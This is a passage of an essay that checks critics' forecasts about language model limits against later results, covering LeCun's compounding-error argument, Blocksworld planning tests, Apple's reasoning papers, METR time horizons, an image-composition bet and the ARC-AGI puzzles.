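The guarantee covers only the calculation. When a version of the model had to turn word problems into calculations for the worksheet, it set up about 7% of them incorrectly.

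## Multi-step reasoning and planning

Errors accumulate over the steps of a long problem, so it seemed safe to predict that language models would fail at such problems. LeCun based a general argument against language models on this, while other critics tested models on toy-block tasks, logic problems and puzzles.

### LeCun's argument

LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a talk at MIT that July, pictures all the texts a model could write as a tree that branches at every token. Correct answers make up a small part of the tree. If each token has a probability e of leaving that part for good, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

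(1 − e)^n

If each token has an independent 1% chance of making an answer wrong, a 100-token answer is right 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 tries. LeCun wrote that language models that produce one token after another "are doomed", and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In posts that the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, he granted that training could lower the error rate but said that nobody could eliminate the problem.

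*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions that the formula needs: e is the same for every token, errors are independent of each other, and a model never recovers from an error. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). His later slides (LeCun, 2025) still state the conclusion, with the independence assumption in parentheses.

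Even if all three assumptions held, it wouldn't follow that language models are doomed. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it can finish with probability s has about

ln s / ln p

steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps the model can finish half the time |
|---|---|
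| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% allows tasks ten times as long, though the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps. Halving the error rate e "merely doubles" the length, as a defender of LeCun quoted in *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* objected, but if developers halved it every four months, the length would grow about 500-fold in three years. The formula limits what any one model can do, but it doesn't limit progress from one model to the next as long as e keeps falling.

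### Testing the assumptions

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a number. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best one in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

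Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on, so e wasn't constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made. This makes sense for a program that learned to continue text, since a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another. Errors were therefore not independent, but the dependence made long tasks more likely to fail than LeCun's formula implies.

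Larger models lasted for more turns, but they too made more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes were in the context. This gives some support to LeCun's (2023) claim, posted that October, that bigger models and more data would not fix language models' limited reasoning and planning.

Reasoning models didn't have this weakness. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers in the record were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues then measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering immediately, managed at most six. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, and GPT-5 managed 2,176. By LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. The task is easier than most long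 problems, though, because a model can add the numbers in any order.

The assumption that models never recover from errors has fared worst. In an early reply to LeCun, a commenter on *Contra LeCun* pointed out that a model writing out its reasoning can notice and correct a wrong answer, so the chance of a wrong final answer can fall as the text gets longer. If e is 1% and the model has only a 5% chance per step of getting back on track, the recovery formula in the previous section gives an accuracy that levels off at 83% instead of falling to zero.

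The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme example. Without Lean to catch mistakes, a model would have needed an error rate of at most about one in 24 million lines to have an even chance of getting all 17 million right. Miranda therefore argues that the useful comparison is between language models with and without a checker.

The chance of a correct answer also depends on which tokens are risky. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) keeps the per-token error rate but sorts tokens by how much they depend on distant parts of the text. Suppose only 50 of an answer's 1,000 tokens involve a real choice, and e is 1% for those and zero for the rest. The answer is then right 61% of the time, compared with once in 23,000 tries if e were 1% for every token. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) still treats every error as corrupting what follows, but counts an output as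 acceptable if it is close enough to the right one.

LeCun's defender had a better argument than the formula. A model that learns by imitating human text sees few examples of the kinds of mistakes it makes, so it doesn't learn to recover from them. Teaching it to recover would take a huge collection of model errors with corrections, which the defender thought was "unlikely to ever exist". Reinforcement learning removed the need for people to write one, because the model produces its own attempts, mistakes included, and the training rewards those that end in a right answer.

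### Was that a major redesign?

Reasoning models still produce one token after another, which LeCun said had to change. In the 2024 interview, he expected many systems to plan their answers within a few years, but said that their blueprint would be "extremely different" from that of existing language models. They would search for a good answer in an abstract space and only then put it into words. When o1 came out later that year, it fit his timing but not his predicted design, because it planned by writing more text.

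He had also objected that a model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so it can't spend more computation on a harder question. Reasoning models get around this by writing more tokens for harder questions.

In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun exempted systems that pick the best of many answers. That exemption covers some of the most successful systems, but not a model like DeepSeek-R1 writing a single chain of reasoning. *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), one listener's notes, lists chain of thought among the things that could solve the problem, though it isn't clear whether the remark was LeCun's. If it was, he had allowed for the solution that later worked. If not, he was wrong to call the problem "not fixable" without a major redesign, unless reinforcement learning counts as one. His description of models that answer immediately was largely right.

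### Kambhampati's blocks

In Blocksworld, a standard test in automated planning since the 1970s, a robot hand moves blocks one at a time. The hand can lift a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. Suppose C sits on A, B stands beside them, and the goal is to have A on B. The shortest plan is to lift C off A, put it on the table, pick up A and put it on B. A plan that starts with "pick up A" may sound sensible, but it fails at the first step because C is still on top of A.

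*Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* (Valmeekam, Olmo, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-3 on block-stacking problems, using a program to check whether each plan worked. The group later repeated the test on newer models with 600 problems of three to five blocks, and made a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld. In that version, "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", and one object "craves" another instead of sitting on it. Apart from the names, the rules and plans are the same.

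| Model | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1% | not compared here |
| GPT-3 with instruction training | 7% | not compared here |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 4% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |

The earlier models saw one solved example before each problem, and o1-preview saw none.

The gap between the columns evidently came from GPT-4's dependence on familiar words about blocks and hands. Compounding errors can't explain the gap, because disguising a problem doesn't lengthen its plan. This dependence was good evidence for Kambhampati's view that language models didn't check their steps.

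In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argued that language models cannot plan or check their own plans by themselves, a broader claim than they had tested. The same group published the o1 results that September in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024). They classified o1 as a "large reasoning model", a different kind of system, so a reader who accepts that classification can say that the claim about language models still stands.

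On problems that needed 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview's score fell to 24%. It identified problems with no solution as unsolvable only 27% of the time, and often proposed a plan anyway. An ordinary planning program solved all the standard problems in a fraction of a second each, at almost no cost.

*The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on harder problems from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a well-known planning program. Disguising the names in the problems made all the language models do worse, but the drop was smaller than in earlier tests of other models. The original failure, on short problems with ordinary names, had disappeared by late 2024. In 2025 the models were still weak on longer and less familiar problems, though this weakness was shrinking.

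### "GPT-4 Can't Reason"

Konstantine Arkoudas, a computer scientist who works on logic and automated proof, published *GPT-4 Can't Reason* in August 2023. He tested GPT-4 on 21 problems, including arithmetic, logic puzzles, scheduling and a small Blocksworld task. In one, a woman had a heart rate of 75 at 9 a.m. and blood pressure of 120/80 at 7 p.m., and she died at 11 p.m. that day. Asked whether she was alive at noon, GPT-4 answered that there wasn't enough information to tell.

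Arkoudas concluded that GPT-4 was "at present" utterly incapable of reasoning. The qualifier "at present" makes this a description of one model rather than a forecast. The paper's title, "GPT-4 Can't Reason", which is what most people remember, omits the qualifier but also refers only to GPT-4.

The conclusion was also stronger than the evidence. A set of 21 problems chosen by the tester can show that a model reasons badly in many areas, but not that it never reasons, especially when the same paper mentions "flashes of analytical brilliance". Rerunning the problems would raise the faults described earlier, above all contamination, because the paper prints the problems in full. New proofs are better evidence about the larger claim. A model can't have copied a new proof from its training data, so a blanket statement that language models can't reason is no longer tenable.

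### Apple's two papers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 grade-school word problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, which suggests that they had partly memorized the originals, but GPT-4o's average hardly changed. Small drops mean little, because the score of a model that is right 95% of the time typically varies by about two points on 100 questions by chance.

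Adding irrelevant details to the problems lowered accuracy by up to 65 percentage points, and by 17.5 for o1-preview. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that "current" language models aren't capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. People on both sides of the debate discussed this as a claim about language models in general, but the tests showed only that models in 2024 were easy to distract, reasoning models less so. The tests had no human comparison group, so it is hard to say how unusual this was. On SimpleBench, which also uses misleading wording, people no longer outscore the best models.

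The second paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves. The models did well with a few disks, but their accuracy fell to zero as more were added. Giving them the solution method didn't help. They also wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles than on easier ones, although they had room to write more.

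Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be running into fundamental barriers. Marcus titled an essay about their paper "A knockout blow for LLMs?"

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply by Lawsen (2025), made two main objections, the first about output limits. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, or some 330,000 tokens at about ten tokens per move, but the models could write at most 64,000. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves instead, models wrote one that worked. But the output limit explains failures only from about 13 disks upward. The accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 had already collapsed at ten disks, where the list of moves takes roughly 10,000 tokens.

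Lawsen also objected to a river-crossing puzzle in which pairs of people have to cross in a boat under certain rules. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so a model that correctly said so would still have got no credit. This was a plain mistake in the test, but it doesn't explain why models failed with only three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

Sinha and colleagues offer a better explanation of the Hanoi results. The models followed the right method for many moves before going wrong, so they had a correct plan but failed to carry it out. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also separates planning from execution, arguing that accumulating errors show only how a model can fail to execute a plan. LeCun's formula shows that such a failure can look sudden even if the model loses no ability on larger puzzles. A model that finishes seven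 disks (127 moves) half the time will, with the same accuracy per move, finish ten disks (1,023 moves) about once in 270 tries. Execution errors don't explain why the models reasoned less on hard puzzles, which remains the most interesting result of the Hanoi paper.

GPT-5 came out two months after the Apple paper. In the test by Sinha and colleagues, it completed 2,176 steps, more than the 2,047 moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 11 disks, though adding numbers is an easier task. The failure the Apple paper measured was real, but it had more to do with the length of the task than with reasoning, and the length at which models fail has kept increasing.

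### How long a task can agents finish?

Puzzles with thousands of identical moves are rare outside tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead uses software tasks and measures their length by how long they take a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR runs each model six times on every task, then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This horizon measures task difficulty, and the model usually finishes much faster than a person.

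Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* gives the figures for two Claude models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest figure, from METR's update of November 20, 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
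| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

METR's recent time horizon estimates are imprecise. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had only 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of those at least once and four reliably. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that systematic errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. Faisal puts that doubling time at about 3.6 months.

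An hour of human time also doesn't equal a fixed number of steps for a model. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth in the table was therefore less impressive than it looks.

In these tests, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each task's six runs were coin flips, all six would succeed on only one task in 64. So most failures come from tasks the model can't do rather than from random slips.

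When error rates vary between tasks, long tasks succeed more often than LeCun's formula predicts from the average rate. Suppose the error rate per step is zero on half of all tasks and 2% on the other half. The average is 1%, and with e at 1% the formula gives a success rate of almost zero at 1,000 steps. The actual rate would be about 50%, because every task in the error-free half would succeed.

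Critics who say that agents are unreliable can point to METR's estimate that Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of only 27 minutes at an 80% success rate, compared with about five hours at 50%. The gap depends partly on the curve METR fits to its results. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) found that other reasonable choices could double the 80% horizons of recent models and cut their 50% horizons by about a third. Even if doubled, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would still be less than an hour. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks.

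Forecasters who expected fast progress also made mistakes, but in the other direction. In January 2026, a Planned Obsolescence writer who now works at METR guessed that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, then raised the guess to more than 100 hours after Opus 4.6 came out.

The same post questions whether task length will keep mattering. Nobody can split an hour of debugging among ten people, but a project that takes months usually consists of many shorter jobs. If agents can test each piece before starting the next, an error in one doesn't have to ruin the others, and a longer project mostly just has more pieces. The author doubts that this will work completely, because someone still has to divide the project well.

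It works best where a test can separate a good piece from a bad one. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also included tasks without an automatic check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work, and a model gets fewer signs that it has made a mistake. LeCun's assumption that errors are permanent may therefore still be roughly right for tasks where nothing exposes the errors.

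## New combinations of familiar parts

Renaming the blocks in a planning problem makes it unfamiliar without making it longer. More generally, the critics expected models to fail whenever familiar parts appeared in an arrangement missing from the training data. Handling such arrangements takes what linguists call composition, the ability to work out a whole from its parts and how they fit together. For example, someone who understands "dog bites man" also understands "man bites dog", even though it describes a less common event.

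Composition matters because the number of combinations grows quickly as parts are added. Ten colors and ten shapes make 100 kinds of object. Two different kinds can be stacked in 9,900 ways, and three different kinds in 970,200. No collection of captioned pictures covers all of these, but a system that composes needs only the 20 words and the meaning of "on top of". The critics thought that neural networks learned many of the combinations but little of the rule for combining parts, and Dziri and colleagues' multiplication experiments suggested the same.

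To test whether a model can handle new combinations of familiar parts, someone has to find one it hasn't seen, which is hard because companies keep their training data secret. Marcus looked for scenes too absurd to be common, and Chollet wrote puzzles and didn't publish them.

### Horse rides astronaut

In April 2022 OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2, a program that turns a caption into a picture. Its best-known picture showed an astronaut riding a horse. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) gave the program 14 deliberately hard captions and looked at ten pictures for each. Five of the captions produced at least one completely correct picture, but no caption produced ten.

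Google announced a rival, Imagen, in May. In *Horse rides astronaut*, Marcus discussed four pictures it drew when asked for a horse riding an astronaut, all of them wrong. Defenders suggested that the model had too much common sense to draw such a thing, or had seen too few examples. Behnam Neyshabur, a Google scientist, then found a wording that produced the right picture.

Marcus took this as proof that Imagen had misunderstood the sentence, since it could draw the scene. He suspected that even when Imagen correctly drew an astronaut riding a horse, it relied more on something like keyword matching than on grammar. He argued that the field needed a system that derives the meaning of a whole from its parts "as a function of their syntax", and that nobody knew how to build one.

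Marcus was probably right about where the fault lay, but he went too far in writing that it could have only one explanation. A model might use the word order and still produce the more common scene, because one short phrase is weak evidence against thousands of pictures of people on horses. More explicit wording would be stronger evidence. If that was the problem, ordinary improvements in how models process captions could fix it without a new kind of system. Marcus acknowledged that Google hadn't let him try Imagen and that his analysis might be wrong.

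*DALL-E 2 Fails to Reliably Capture Common Syntactic Processes* (Leivada, Murphy and Marcus, 2022) tested that program more systematically, on eight features of grammar including word order, negation and comparatives. Marcus later tried the horse prompt on Google's Gemini, which took several rounds to produce one correct picture in a batch of three. In *It's like déjà vu all over again*, he concluded that there had been no progress on composition.

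All of these are reports on existing models. The dated forecast came from an argument on Alexander's blog.

### Five pictures and $100

Alexander wrote in June 2022 that he expected "a few months of future research" to fix DALL-E 2's mix-ups. A commenter called Vitor thought this naive. Vitor argued that drawing what a sentence describes takes "an actual internal world model", and that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building general artificial intelligence.

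They agreed on a test for June 1, 2025, using whichever image model Alexander thought best at the time. It had to draw these scenes:

1. In stained glass, a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that holds a key in its mouth.
2. In oils, a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat.
3. As digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail.
4. As a 3D render, an astronaut in space, holding a fox that wears lipstick.
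5. In pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral, holding a red basketball.

The model would get ten tries at each of the five scenes. Alexander would win if, for three of the scenes, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. If the two bettors disagreed, the writer Gwern would judge.

In September 2022, Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He had tried several new models, and counted three scenes as passes for Imagen and two for Parti, another Google model, which drew a third correctly on its eleventh try. Imagen would not draw people, so Alexander had replaced them all with robots.

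Alexander's readers objected to the grading. They said the bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, the robot in the last picture didn't look much like a farmer, and its basketball was closer to orange than red. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labeling company Surge AI, had his professional labelers judge the pictures, and they accepted only the one of the cat. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus objected to the larger conclusion and wrote that current systems were "still really weak on compositionality". Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait.

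| Date | Model | Scenes passed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 according to Alexander, 1 according to Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 according to Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 according to Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 according to Alexander; Gwern agreed that he had won |

Even in late 2024, the number of passes depended on the grader, since *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave that model four. GPT-4o's results were less open to dispute. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) reports that GPT-4o got every scene right on the first try. Gwern was willing to call the ball red, given the picture's overall yellow tint.

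Vitor lost the bet, but Alexander's original guess of a few months was also wrong. By Surge AI's count, the models' passes rose from one to two in the 16 months after his premature claim. Metaculus forecasters on *AI image model bet in 2023* (2022) also expected faster progress, giving a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Chen during 2023, but none did.

The terms were also generous to the models. Alexander would probably have won the bet with a model that got each scene right in only one picture out of ten. Such a model has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of at least one success in ten tries, and about a 77% chance of passing at least three of five scenes. GPT-4o's first-try successes are much better evidence than the terms required.

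### What the bet left open

The day after Alexander announced that he had won the bet, Marcus agreed in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won, but denied that anyone had mastered composition. Marcus had thought it "a stupid bet" from the start, because the five prompts were public for three years and a company could train a model on pictures made to match them.

He had a new prompt on which GPT-4o failed four times in a row. The prompt described five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads, and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had one wheel. Alexander had also found a failure, on a prompt for a fox wearing lipstick, holding a basketball and reading a newspaper while a raven with a key sat on its shoulder.

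Long prompts are hard for the same reason as long calculations. The stage scene contains about a dozen separate requirements. A model that meets each one 90% of the time would get all 12 right in 28% of its pictures, and would fail four times in a row about a quarter of the time. But each error in Marcus's picture made a person, bear or bicycle look more normal than the prompt asked, much as Imagen had put the astronaut back on top of the horse. These errors don't look random, which supports his view that the model was still relying on familiar scenes.

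The same essay contains evidence that GPT-4o had done more than memorize Alexander's prompts. Marcus reports that it correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist holds a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. That scene wasn't one of Alexander's five, but it is about as complicated as they are.

Marcus then predicted that such counterexamples would "still be easy to find at the end of 2027" because of limits inherent in language models. He had just found half a dozen in under an hour, which is a reasonable definition of "easy" to use when scoring the prediction in a year.

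This evidence comes from image generators, but it bears on language models because the program has to work out from a sentence which word belongs with which. Marcus argued that the failure lay in this step, not in the drawing. A correct picture of an unusual scene shows that the program identified the relations in the sentence, but a wrong one may only mean that it draws badly.

### Chollet's puzzles

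Chollet thinks that a person facing an unfamiliar problem combines small procedures they already know into a new one on the spot. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure this ability. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

Here is a small made-up example, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and 2 for red:

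```
 Example 1          Example 2          Test
1 0 0   0 0 2      0 1 0   0 2 0      1 1 0   ? ? ?
1 0 0 → 0 0 2      1 1 0 → 0 2 2      0 1 0 → ? ? ?
1 1 0   0 2 2      0 0 0   0 0 0      0 1 0   ? ? ?
```

In the first example, the blue shape flips from left to right and turns red. The second fits the same rule, and rules out simpler ones such as "move the shape to the right-hand edge and make it red". Flipping the test grid gives 011, 010, 010, and recoloring it gives

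```
0 2 2
0 2 0
0 2 0
```

Both steps are familiar to anyone who has used a paint program. The solver has to notice that this puzzle needs those two and no others. With 50 simple operations to choose from, there are 2,500 ways to apply two in order, 125,000 ways to apply three, and over 300 million ways to apply five. A program can check any guess against the examples, so it can try one combination after another until something fits. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), brute-force search of this kind had solved up to half of the puzzles years earlier. Chollet preferred to have a neural network suggest which combinations to try first.

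### What Chollet said language models would not do

ARC Prize, the organization that now runs the tests, held a public competition in 2024 with a target score of 85%. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), the competition report dated December 5, said the five-year-old test "remains unbeaten" and called it the most important unsolved benchmark in AI. Work that year had raised the best score from 33% to 55.5%.

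Fifteen days later Chollet announced that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had passed the target. In the announcement he also gave his clearest account of what he thought earlier models couldn't do. He described a language model as a store of millions of small programs absorbed from human writing, from which it retrieves and runs the one that best fits the prompt. He said such a system could become good at anything with the right training data, but it "cannot adapt to novelty or pick up new skills on ...".

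| System | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 0% | |
| GPT-4 | near 0% | |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 5% | |
| Many competition entries combined | 81% | |
| o3 preview, 6 attempts per puzzle | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 87.5% | $4,560 |

For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. On the 100 puzzles given to OpenAI's model, the expensive setting solved about 12 more than the cheap one and cost about $453,000 more, or around $38,000 per extra puzzle. ARC Prize estimated the model's costs from the later price of a related model.

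Chollet called o3's result a "genuine breakthrough" and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". He also took it as support for his own view, arguing that o3 proved "architecture is everything" because nobody could have got these scores by spending more on GPT-4.

### Did o3 refute him?

The claim held up well if it was about models that answer without reasoning first. Over four years, much larger models and more data raised the score from 0% to 5%. As late as March 2026, new models of this kind still did poorly on the original puzzles. Chollet had also said what was missing, a way to recombine knowledge while working on the problem, and o3 was far better at that. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page still lists "base LLMs" and "reasoning systems" separately.

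But most people would call o3 a language model, and he was guessing when he explained why it was something else. He wrote that outsiders could "only speculate" about how it worked, then suggested that it searched through many possible chains of reasoning, with a second model to judge them. OpenAI had described o1, o3's predecessor, more simply as a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason better in writing. If o3 worked the same way, the change he attributed to "architecture" was mainly a change in training. It also wasn't quite the system he had been recommending because, as he pointed out, its "programs" were instructions in ordinary language, which a computer can't run and check against the examples.

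OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public practice puzzles. This was fair, since the practice set exists for training and the test puzzles were private. But nobody had tested a version without that training, so the score shows that o3 could solve new puzzles of a familiar type, but not that it could adapt to any new task.

The prediction was right if it meant that language models that answer at once couldn't do this, which held for the models of its time and for more than a year afterward, but the broader reading, that nothing built on a language model would do it, was false by December 2024. Chollet can defend the narrower reading better than most critics could, because he said publicly on the day of the result that the limitation no longer applied to o3.

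### The forecast for the second version

In the same announcement, Chollet predicted that the next version of the test would be much harder for o3. He said the model's score would "potentially" fall below 30% even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person with no training would score more than 95%. The prediction is unusually specific about the model, test, score and amount of computing power, though the word "potentially" weakens it.

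This prediction is hard to score for two reasons. Chollet helped write the new test, so he had some control over the result, though he had to keep the puzzles easy for people. OpenAI also said that the o3 it released in April 2025 was not the model he had tested.

The 2025 results still fit the forecast. ARC-AGI-2, released that March, kept the grids but used more complicated rules. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of the 1,455 teams in that year's competition reached 24%. The teams had to work within tight computing limits, so their scores are only indirect evidence about o3.

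Many of the best 2025 entries used what Chollet and colleagues call a refinement loop. For each puzzle, the system writes a candidate solution, checks it against the examples and revises it. ARC Prize (2025) expected such methods to improve AI reasoning further in 2026. The results released on December 4, 2026 support this prediction. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25% with a system that runs offline.

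Faisal also mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. GPT-3, which was over 2,000 times larger, got nothing right on the easier first version of the test. The comparison is good evidence for Chollet's view that size was never the main obstacle. It also makes the test look less general than its name suggests, because a program that small presumably can do little besides grid puzzles.

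### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and a few permitted actions, and nobody explains the rules or the goal. A typical player experiments to learn what each action does, then combines those discoveries into a plan. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who are new to the game.

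At first the models failed almost completely. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May, reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores rose soon afterward.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
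| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The last two columns come from a controlled comparison in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports scores for two setups at six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard setup, the model chooses which notes to carry forward as it plays and keeps no other record of how it reached its conclusions. In the other setup, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, the software also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets long.

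In the standard setup, without its earlier reasoning, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on the effort level. With that reasoning, the same model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% on the same test, so the effort level hardly mattered. Astra could therefore combine the rules of an unfamiliar game, and its lower scores seem to have come mostly from no longer having the results of its earlier reasoning.

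Earlier models showed the same pattern. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once the software kept the model's reasoning. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan with it. Two Claude models together scored about 99% on the public games this way in July. The second model replayed the games on which the first did badly, and the better score counted.

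Astra, too, wrote rules as programs when it could run code, which is close to what Chollet meant by recombining knowledge. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then one that added the rules of combat, and then another that added moving patrols. ARC Prize doesn't treat those runs as a fair comparison with people, because the people in the comparison group had no such tools.

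ARC Prize had also predicted that models would still need more actions than people, even in the games they finished. It tested about 500 members of the public to set the human baseline. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize said it had expected otherwise.

### How long each version lasted

In December 2024, Chollet wrote that people will know general intelligence has arrived when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This implies his most ambitious prediction, that until then someone will always be able to create another such task. Kelly and colleagues' exam of easy questions shows that this was still possible in November 2026.

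How long each version went unsolved is more informative. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, and ARC-AGI-2 lasted about 20 months under the competition's rules. ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months if the model is allowed to keep its reasoning, but it is still unsolved under the standard setup.

ARC Prize plans a fourth version of its test for early 2027. According to Faisal, its tasks will require new ideas. Most people don't find it easy to come up with new ideas either, so unless ordinary people can do the tasks, a model's failure won't be much evidence of the gap between people and models that Chollet set out to measure.

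## False statements presented as fact

Marcus predicted hallucinations for GPT-4, 2024 and 2025, wording the prediction differently each time. Other critics said hallucinations would never be eliminated, while people in the industry gave dates by which they would be gone. Whether these predictions were right depends on their wording even more than it did for arithmetic, because the best models make far fewer false statements than those of 2022 but still make some.

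### One forecast in several wordings

In December 2022, Marcus wrote that GPT-4's hallucinations would "still be common, and easily induced". Only a low rate of hallucination in everyday use could have shown that they weren't common, and only failed attempts to induce them could have shown that they weren't easily induced.

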